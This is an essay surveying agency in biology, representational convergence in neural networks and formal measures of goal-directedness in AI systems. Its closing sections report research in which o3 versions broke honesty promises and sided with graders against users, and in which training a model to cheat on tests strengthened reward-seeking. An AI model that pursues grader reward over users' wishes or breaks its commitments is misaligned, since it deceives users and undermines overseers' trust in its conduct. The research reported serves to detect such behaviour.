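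DiFrisco and Gawne prefer to describe apparent choices in the language of dynamical systems. When glucose runs short and lactose is available, *E. coli* switches on a group of genes for digesting lactose. Some biologists call this a decision, but the cell is also a system with two stable states that switches between them when conditions change. Heated fluids also switch this way, from one pattern of flow to another. One could describe the two-headed planarians the same way, as tissue that has moved from a one-headed stable state to a two-headed one. This description is compatible with the idea that the tissue stores a target, and its advantage is that researchers can look for the feedback that keeps each state stable.

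In *A response to "Biological agency"*, the science writer Philip Ball replies to the critique that agency is a phenomenon that has mechanisms, and that it is a category error to treat it as a rival to them. Nobody objects to the word "photosynthesis" because chemists can describe each step without it, or to "melting" because physicists can talk about hydrogen bonds. And although selection gave animals eyes, explaining vision also requires optics and neuroscience.

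Ball thinks adaptation alone predicts very little about behaviour. It is adaptive for foxes to chase hares, but a fox may ignore a hare because it is tired, has cubs to look after or doesn't expect to succeed. Ignoring the hare could be adaptive in each of these cases too. A theory of agency would describe how animals combine such considerations and settle conflicts between them, ideally in terms that apply to more than one species.

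Ball's reply answers the claim that agency isn't real, but it doesn't provide the missing research programme. "Photosynthesis" is a useful word because chemists have identified the steps of the process it names and can measure its rate. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Ball concedes that there is no proper theory of agency yet. Henry Potter, a researcher he interviewed, thinks the best way forward is to find ways to measure agency's different dimensions. The chemotaxis experiments seem to do this, since they measure how well a cell turns information into progress. But Mattingly and colleagues made that measurement with information theory and biochemistry, and didn't need a concept of agency.

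The biologist Sonia Sultan and her colleagues claim more for agency than Ball does. They argue that it fills gaps left by gene-focused explanations, because organisms regulate their own structure and activity in response to conditions. For instance, an animal that tries a new food can expose its descendants to different selection pressures. Biologists already study this as "behavioural drive", so the dispute is partly about whether the process needs another name.

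### Real agents and as-if agents

The philosopher Samir Okasha asks people who say organisms have agency to specify what they mean. In his view, "agency" is often just a fancy name for an organism's ability to vary its response to conditions, which no biologist denies. The claim that organisms are real agents, and don't merely behave as if they were, is much stronger.

Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, summarises the concepts that Okasha distinguishes. The weakest counts anything whose actions have an internal source as an agent, while the strongest requires an agent to act on a prior mental intention. Concepts in between involve some standard of success or failure but don't require an intention. *E. coli* easily meets the weakest requirement, but so do many things that aren't alive. For example, DiFrisco and Gawne note that a moon's internal composition affects how much tides heat it.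 No one has shown that a bacterium meets the strongest requirement.

Experiments can help distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit in animals. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, away from the lever. When these rats could press the lever again, with no pellets arriving, they pressed it less than other rats did. A simple habit of pressing would have been unaffected, because pressing had never made the rats ill. The rats seemed to know that pressing produced pellets and to no longer want them. Rats trained for much longer kept pressing even after the pellets had made them ill, so the same behaviour can be goal-directed at one stage and habitual at another.

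This weakens DiFrisco and Gawne's claim that there can be empirical grounds for attributing goals other than reproductive success only to people, who can report what they are thinking. But it doesn't support attributing goals to frog legs or flatworm tissue unless someone devises a comparable test for them.

### What happens when something is moved

Bourrat and Barron ask which biological things are candidates for having goals, leaving aside whether anything represents its goals. Their test is to move something at random within its normal surroundings. The results vary a great deal with the level of organisation.

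A human gene moved to a random place in the nucleus would generally not be copied, because copying starts only at particular sites in the DNA and an isolated gene lacks one. Outside the nucleus, nothing would repair the gene, and the cell might destroy it as foreign DNA. A gene is therefore not a candidate agent, even though biologists usefully describe genes as if they were trying to spread. Some stretches of DNA, called autonomous retrotransposons, do pass the test inside a cell because they code for the proteins that copy them.

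A free-living cell passes easily, since it can feed and divide almost anywhere in the water it normally inhabits. Many cells in an animal's body can survive for some time if moved, but a long motor neuron can't. Honeybee hives also pass, since beekeepers routinely move them and the colonies go on growing and splitting. A tissue usually fails. A skin graft, for example, dies unless blood vessels reach it. Lab-grown meat also fails, even if we treat the laboratory as its normal environment, because it would die almost anywhere there outside the equipment used to grow it.

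The results also depend on which surroundings count as normal. A chromosome passes the test if we consider only the nucleus but fails if we consider the whole cell. Bourrat and Barron accept that this choice is partly arbitrary and compare it to a well-known problem in probability. A person's chance of dying this year depends on whether we group them with people of their age, occupation or medical history, and no general rule determines which group is right.

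A bigger problem is that the test measures self-maintenance rather than goal-directedness. A worker honeybee moved to a random place away from its hive would soon die and would almost certainly leave no offspring, so it fails the test. Yet a worker bee can find flowers and return home by new routes, which is a clear case of reaching the same outcome by different means. Conversely, something could pass just because it is tough enough to survive almost anywhere. The test is more useful for deciding whose survival a behaviour serves than for identifying goal-directed behaviour.

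The test separates cases from Levin's experiments that he tends to group together. A planarian fragment can regrow into a complete worm almost anywhere in its normal habitat, so it is a reasonable candidate for agency. The stump of a frog's leg is not, since it would die without the frog. Bourrat and Barron would attribute any goal of regrowing the leg to the whole animal. Levin and Resnik could reply that talking about the leg's own target helps them to regrow it. Bourrat and Barron would accept that as useful shorthand, but not as a discovery about what the leg is.

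### Would anyone have found these results anyway?

Levin and Resnik's best argument is historical. They say that researchers got the experimental results by applying ideas from the study of minds to cells and tissues, and that knowledge of the genes and proteins involved, though consistent with the results, wasn't enough to discover them. A mechanistic explanation given afterwards doesn't show that a mechanist would have thought of the experiment.

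This is hard to check, because nobody can rerun the history of biology without the language of goals. Some cases are more doubtful than others, though. Gerhard Fankhauser described the newts with large cells in the 1940s while studying the effects of extra chromosomes, long before Levin's programme. Toxicologists could have discovered the barium-tolerant heads by leaving the worms in the solution long enough. The frog treatment drew heavily on ordinary knowledge of scarring, inflammation and nerve growth. Levin's approach may have encouraged the researchers to try a single day's treatment and wait, but that isn't evidence that nobody else would have done so.

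The two-headed planarians are a better candidate, since the idea of a stored target gives researchers a reason to cut the worms again after treatment ends. Levin and Resnik also mention work on Pavlovian conditioning in gene networks. Pavlov's dogs heard a sound whenever they received food and came to salivate at the sound alone. Researchers similarly pair two stimuli and test whether a gene network starts to respond to one that previously had no effect. Someone who thought of the network only as chemistry would have little reason to try this. If it works reliably in living cells, doctors might be able to train tissue to respond to a harmless substance as it does to a drug.

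Goal language has also led biologists astray. In the 1960s, V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group. Critics replied that individuals who didn't hold back would leave more offspring, and most biologists came to agree. Bourrat and Barron therefore value goal-based explanations chiefly as a source of hypotheses. DiFrisco and Gawne also want a concrete case that existing explanations can't explain better than agency does. One way to look for such a case would be to list disturbances that no one has yet tried on regenerating animals, have supporters and critics predict which ones the animals will overcome, and do the experiments. A good test would include cases like Sperry's rotated eyes, where the animal fails, because a theory that always predicts success would get them wrong.

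## Experiments on neural networks: do they learn the same concepts?

Neural networks are a good place to test whether different learners arrive at the same abstractions. A researcher can train a network from scratch many times, changing the data, the design or only the random starting values, and then look inside each one. Nobody can rerun evolution this way to see whether frogs would turn out the same.

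### Comparing two networks

A network processes a picture or a sentence in stages called layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers, its representation. Researchers compare two networks by checking which items have similar representations in each, because the seventeenth number in one network's list doesn't correspond to the seventeenth in the other's. They give both networks the same 1,000 pictures and find each picture's ten nearest neighbours in each network. If 6 of a picture's 10 neighbours are the same in both networks, the overlap is 0.6. The score is the average overlap over all the pictures, and unrelated networks would score about 0.01. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give one the pictures and the other their captions.

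Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure on 78 vision models and found that the models that solved more visual tasks were more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those in the vision models. They proposed that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond to pictures and text in the hypothesis.

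Huh and colleagues suggested that fewer representations work for a network with many tasks, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one. But the highest overlap between vision and language models was only 0.16, meaning they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. The researchers left open whether the rest was noise or real disagreement. Their mathematical argument also assumes that a picture and its caption contain the same information, which is rarely true. They acknowledged that convergence might also occur because developers often want AI systems to reason like people.

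### Larger networks look more alike by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a network's size can distort these comparisons. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' similarities between all pairs of items at once. If each network produces a list of d random numbers for each of n items, their CKA score is about d/(d + n). With 1,024 items, the score is 0.5 for lists of 1,024 numbers and 0.89 for lists of 8,192, although the networks have nothing in common. This happens because long random lists are all about equally unlike one another, so both networks show the same uninformative pattern of similarities.

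Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

The remedy is to shuffle the captions so they no longer match their pictures and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. Doing this hundreds of times gives the range of scores that chance alone produces. If 95% of the shuffled scores are below 0.30 and the real score is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14, while a real score below 0.30 would be corrected to zero.

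Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a pair's CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as models improve, their representations become more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

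### Which items are linked, and how closely

Nearest-neighbour overlap differs from CKA in that it looks only at small neighbourhoods and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences by using a larger-scale measure that also ignores distances. This measure is the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the items.

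After correction for chance, all 204 pairs had significantly similar trees, and the similarity generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the two networks. A setting called τ controls how strict this penalty is. The last two columns of the table show how much of the original score remained.

| τ | Credit for a link whose length differs by 10% | Nearest neighbours | Spanning tree |
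|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths ignored | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores were bound to fall as the test became stricter, and the last row requires almost identical lengths. The weaker trend is more informative, because larger models no longer agreed much better than smaller ones under strict settings. You et al. concluded that models converge on which items are linked, at both small and large scales, but much less on distances.

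The evidence for the large scale is weaker than it looks. The spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The two measures had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs, but some of that correlation comes from this overlap.

The collection also had only 1,024 pictures, so a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might now find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Overlaps between two vision models, or between two language models, were still between 0.35 and 0.62.

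When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language models stayed steady as the collection grew. The earlier studies had compared the nearest ten of 1,024 items, which is also about 1%, so they had measured agreement on broad categories. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models ranked by tests of knowledge and reasoning, agreement with vision models also levelled off as ability increased.

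### The same world or the same data?

Networks might agree on broad categories such as cars and dogs because those categories exist in the world, or because people were already using them when they wrote the training captions and chose the photographs. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports further similarities between models but acknowledges that separating the two explanations at scale remains an open question.

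Smaller experiments show that training data and tasks both affect how similar networks' representations are. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks on datasets whose overlap they controlled. Greater overlap went with more similar representations. They also trained two networks to name different features of the same images of coloured shapes and digits. The more features the two tasks had in common, the more similar the representations were. Sharing both data and tasks had the strongest effect.

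Shared design may also make networks look similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models had a CKA score of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 after training. CKA can be high even for networks with random weights, so this result may reflect the measure more than the models.

Models of matter are a better test, because they depend less on human descriptions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, and others as the positions of its atoms in space. The two kinds had partly similar representations, and the better a model was at predicting a material's energy, the closer its representations were to those of the best model. But on structures very different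 from their training data, nearly all the models produced representations that held little information. Training data influenced the representations more than design did. For instance, the representations of a model trained on small molecules differed sharply from those of a model with a very similar design trained on materials.

Networks that behave alike can have different internal representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes networks that went through the same training stages in different orders and ended with almost the same accuracy on images of digits, 98.73% and 98.69%. Their representations differed, and in the main experiment longer training did not eliminate the difference.

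### Beliefs about hidden states

A sharper test uses data whose hidden structure the researchers chose. Suppose a source repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random binary digit, and an observer starts reading at an unknown point. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the random digit must come next. If they are 1 and 0, the next digit could be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second.

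An observer's belief state is the set of probabilities they assign to the source's possible hidden states. An ideal predictor must keep the two belief states in this example distinct, even though both give the same prediction for the next digit. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also keep such belief states distinct when trained only to predict the next symbol.

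Shai and colleagues chose a source with three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the ideal observer's belief states form a fractal. They fitted a linear formula to the network's activity on 20% of the sequences, and the formula reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the fractal collapsed to a point, so the formula could not have produced it from arbitrary data. A second source had 36 belief states, many with the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) far better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31).

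*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) gives the best evidence. The networks were trained on data from three sources, two of which cannot be generated by any model with a finite number of ordinary hidden states. The mathematics of quantum theory describes one of these two compactly, and a more general theory describes the other, though nothing about the data or the networks is physically quantum. In transformers and LSTMs, an older design, the angles between representations matched the predicted angles with an R² of 0.99 or higher. Finite approximations of the sources matched much less well, with an R² between 0.36 and 0.88. Two other designs also learned the predicted shapes, but untrained networks did not show them.

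*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks divide the world into parts. The researchers combined five independent sources, each with three hidden dimensions, into one stream of symbols. Tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones, so that tracking the sources separately lost information. Transformers still began with about ten dimensions and added more only later. This suggests that transformers have a built-in bias towards representing the world as separate parts. Because of this bias, two transformers could agree on parts that the world doesn't have. Older network designs showed the effect less clearly.

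These sources are much simpler than language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in ordinary prose by shifting a language model's internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions as it wrote. The direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a small network on 400,000 of these documents. The network's activity gave a rough estimate of an ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49) and identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

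The network's average activity for the eight directions also contained a ring in the correct order, and this order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. To rule out leftover activity from the previous direction, Jerpelea used only text written before the first change of direction. A control network trained on text in which any direction could follow any other did not learn the ring. Nobody had a concept of this ring or wrote about it, so the network can only have learned it from the statistics of the text.

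Reading a belief from a network doesn't show that the network uses it, but *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) provides some evidence that networks do use such beliefs. Language models that have to infer the average and spread of some numbers represent their estimates on curved surfaces. Moving a model's activity along the surface changed the intended belief with fewer side effects than moving it in a straight line.

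### How far this supports natural abstractions

The belief-state experiments strongly support a theory of prediction, because networks of different designs trained on the same source represent what an ideal predictor needs to know. This is much as Nayebi's result about agents with the same memory states would suggest. But since the networks learned from the same kind of data, the experiments don't show that learners with different experiences would learn the same concepts. A hidden state also usually isn't a natural latent, because an observer can't read it from each part of the data alone. For example, in the pattern "0, 1, random digit", no single digit reveals the position in the pattern.

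The comparisons of vision and language involve different kinds of data, but they measure only which items each network represents as similar. Suppose one network sorts coins by size and another by value, in a country where larger coins are worth more. Each coin would have the same nearest neighbours in both networks, although they sort by different properties, until the country minted a large coin of low value. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that similarity between representations doesn't establish what they represent, and recommends studying how networks use them in tasks.

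The evidence so far favours a modest version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which networks recover strong statistical structure in their data and agree on broad categories. It doesn't show that they would find the same concepts in data that people hadn't already organised.

Jerpelea's method could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could have two different language models write separate collections of documents on unrelated subjects, with the same ring of eight states planted in both. A third collection would connect the same states in a different order. If networks agree because they share documents, two networks trained on separate collections with the same ring should agree about its order no more than two trained on different rings. If they agree because of the hidden structure, the two trained on the same ring should agree nearly as much as two trained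 on the same collection. Planting the ring in text for one network and in images for the other would be a harder test.

To test natural latents, researchers could plant two equally predictive variables in the text, one that can be inferred from any single paragraph and another that can be inferred only from several paragraphs together. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees agreement only about the first, so if networks agreed equally well about both, their agreement would need another explanation. Researchers could then shift one network's activity one step around the ring, translate that change into the other network's activity, and check whether the second network's predictions change as they would if the hidden state itself had moved.

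## Measuring whether an AI system pursues goals

A neural network can represent a hidden state accurately without trying to change it, so researchers need a separate way to measure whether a system pursues goals. Three groups have proposed formal measures that draw on Dennett's intentional stance, but their tests are very different.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between two hypotheses. If the system is a device, some rule fixes how it responds to each input. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the actions that serve it best. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely can watch the system and apply Bayes' rule:

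P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis is that the triangle has the goal of reaching one of the balloons, though it may make mistakes. The device hypothesis is that it responds only to its own last move and to what is in the square ahead. That gives 24 possible situations and 4²⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁴, possible rules. Each hypothesis spreads its probability over all its goals or rules, so including one that happens to fit counts only a little in its favour.

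The table shows how badly each hypothesis predicted four paths, measured as −ln P(behaviour). Lower numbers are better.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to one in favour of an agent. The method also attributes the clumsy path to an agent, because a simple rule would be unlikely to reach that balloon. For the random path, it gives a 92% probability of a device, but only because it compares no hypotheses other than agent and device. A third hypothesis, that each move is random, would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either.

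A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent, because "heat when the room is too cold" describes it about as simply as "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can play well just by reacting to the current position. Describing those reactions takes an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A system can therefore be purely reactive inside and still be easier to describe as an agent.

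The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. If these devices include every computer program, one of them will be a program that can simulate an agent with any goal. The agent hypothesis can then be better than the device hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, set by the length of that simulator's description. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting a program's running time against it, which makes the simulator a less attractive explanation.

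### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

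Suppose a mouse stands on ice between two squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square 10% of the time. The mouse reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time and slips into the other one 25% of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time, heading right succeeds only 30% of the time and heading left succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that has learned about the change will head left, so it passes the test.

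The same test works on a thermostat and on the stone in the pipe.

1. List the variables. For the thermostat, these are its switch, the heater and the room's temperature. For the stone, they are its size, the pipe's width and the flow of water.
2. Change how the world responds, and give the system a chance to find out. Rewire the heater so that it cools the room, and widen the pipe.
3. Check whether the system adapts. The thermostat still switches on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The stone stays the same size, and water flows past it. Neither is an agent.
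4. Repeat the test with the process that made the system included. Engineers who knew that the heater cooled the room would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The geological processes that formed the stone would not have made a bigger one to fit a wider pipe.

Like the thermostat, *E. coli* probably doesn't count as an agent by this test. It swims toward a form of aspartate that it can't digest, and if that form became common, probably only evolution would change the habit. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that in reinforcement learning, the training process counts as an agent but the trained network generally doesn't, because its policy is usually frozen once training ends. This seems less true of language models, which can read about a change and respond to it without further training.

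The test can also separate goals from means. If an experimenter gives the mouse cheese equally often wherever it stands, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, assuming that agents respond optimally to every change. The proof also excludes some important cases. For example, when a robot and a human share a goal, the procedure incorrectly identifies them as one agent.

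### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time.

1. Choose a decision and a possible goal. The decision is which way to go, and the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
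2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave, assuming as little else as possible. The probability of each action is then proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. When β is 0, the mouse moves at random.
3. Find the β that best predicts the mouse. Here it is ln 2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 of going toward the cheese.
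4. Compare this prediction with a random guess. The average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50 for the prediction and ln ½ = −0.69 for the guess, so the score is 0.19.

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese and a mouse that always avoids it both score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The avoidance counts because a mouse that reliably fails at a task probably isn't failing by accident.

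When the goal is unknown, a researcher can search many utility functions for the one with the highest MEG score. Abel and colleagues note that a utility function that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour, because no action is ever a mistake. But such a function predicts random behaviour and so scores zero, which means the search can't succeed just by choosing it.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a windy grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was three squares. An easier goal gives a lower score because more policies achieve it, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. When the researchers searched for the best-fitting utility function instead of using the given goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed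 for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be pursuing only those.

### One thermostat, three answers

The three measures can give different results for the same simple system. To apply MEG to a thermostat, suppose the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm and the thermostat always sets the heater correctly. For a stone, suppose the ground is equally likely to slope left or right, and an observer treats the direction the stone rolls as its decision and reaching low ground as its goal.

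| Measure | Thermostat | Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent against device | Borderline | Device |
| Response to changed effects | Agent only with its design process | Not an agent |
| MEG | 0.69 out of 0.69 | 0.69 out of 0.69 |

The stone gets the maximum MEG score because it always rolls downhill and MEG compares the goal only with random guessing. Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a mechanical rule, and "roll whichever way the ground slopes" predicts the stone's motion as well as any goal could. A high MEG score is therefore weak evidence of agency unless researchers have also ruled out a simple mechanism that predicts the behaviour equally well.

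MacDermott and colleagues give another example, in which MEG and Kenton and colleagues' procedure give different results. They describe one mouse in two ways, with and without separate variables for how the cheese's location and the mouse's behaviour are determined. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version with the extra variables, while MEG gives both versions the same score. But MEG has a related weakness, because it measures behaviour only in the situations a system actually reaches. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different places. Changing the system's circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help distinguish a real goal from something that usually accompanies it.

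All three measures rely on behaviour and require someone to choose the variables first. A poor choice can make the result meaningless. For example, any deterministic policy can get the maximum MEG score if the supposed goal is to take exactly the actions it takes. Scoring a language model on the goal of producing the text it produces would therefore reveal very little.

### Do language models use the abilities they have?

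A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this confusion by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities toward a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

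One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. With five blocks to choose from, choosing at random gives an average height of 15 cm and choosing perfectly gives 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17.25 cm, but its towers average only 16.8 cm. It gained 1.8 cm over random choice when its measurements allowed a gain of 2.25 cm, so its score is 1.8/2.25 = 0.8.

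The researchers gauged what each model could do by asking it only to estimate the height of a single block, then simulating a builder that made the same errors but otherwise chose perfectly. In other tasks, the model had to plan two towers of equal height and build them while the program sometimes changed the model's actions or interrupted with text from Wikipedia.

The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results,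 though not to the level its abilities allowed.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. But a low score doesn't necessarily show a lack of goals. Developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those goals instead. The method also assumes that short tasks reveal a model's full ability, and the models tested are now old.

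*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one agent by changing its surroundings. The agent was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant features that looked like goals, but it coped well with changes that left the task equally hard. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activity, before and after it reasoned. Such evidence could eventually help distinguish systems that behave alike for different reasons.

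### Do a model's stated preferences fit together?

A researcher can also ask a model what it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether a single utility function could account for each language model's choices across many scenarios. The more capable models had more coherent preferences, which the paper presents as evidence that value systems emerge as models improve.

Some consistency would occur by chance. If someone chooses between each pair of three options by tossing a coin, their preferences are circular only a quarter of the time. With more options, consistency by chance becomes very unlikely, so a good fit across many choices is evidence of structure. But a survey that makes the model choose one option from each pair can't detect incomplete preferences, and the coherence arguments also tend to assume that preferences are complete.

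A more serious criticism is that a model's answers can change with the wording of the question. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) studied this by starting a new session for every question, so the model had no memory of earlier ones. According to the paper, this set-up amplifies the effects of wording because the model has nothing else to go on. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C under one wording and C, B, A under another. A utility function can fit either ranking perfectly, but no single function can fit both. Researchers would need to test whether a utility function fitted to answers under one wording predicts answers under others. Even a model that passed this test might not act on its stated preferences.

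### What a model believes its grader wants

Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI went further and changed what models believed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* tests whether a model does what it thinks will earn a high score from its grader, the automatic procedure that evaluates its answers in training. When the grader rewards helpfulness, ordinary behaviour can't show whether a model is seeking a high score or trying to help, so the researchers made what the grader rewards conflict with what users want.

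Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If each copy writes code in the style that the grader prefers according to its documents, the model is following the grader and not the users.

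Both parts of this design matter. When the researchers simply told GPT-5.5 what its grader wanted, it recognised the conflict as a test and sided with the user. Describing only one party's preferences also failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. The researchers then checked their two-sided method on three models they had trained, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

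They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing tasks | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
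| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions also sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their preferences among the other three changed much less, so training seems to have affected the grader's influence in particular. Selection models of training, such as van der Weij and colleagues', are meant to explain this kind of trend. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points.

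This is the best of the measurements on language models, because it shows that changing a model's belief about what will be rewarded changes what the model does. But the documents might favour one party in a way the researchers didn't notice, and the results cover only coding tasks. They also don't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A follow-up based on Kenton and colleagues' way of separating goals from means could convince a model that approval no longer has any further consequences and test whether the model still seeks it.

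Some evidence also comes from the internals of newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easy to cheat in from other environments. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

### Relative to a frame, but still measurable

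These measurements all depend on choices the researcher makes, as Abel and colleagues' argument about frames would suggest. Even an agent's boundary can shift with what the agent is doing. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or of their surroundings, depending on how they are using it.

Abel and colleagues' argument is convincing for a yes-or-no verdict on agency, but it might not hold for every quantity we could measure. In relativity, the distance and the time between two events both depend on the observer, but a particular combination of them is the same for all observers. Nobody has found a similar combination for agency, though the argument doesn't rule one out.

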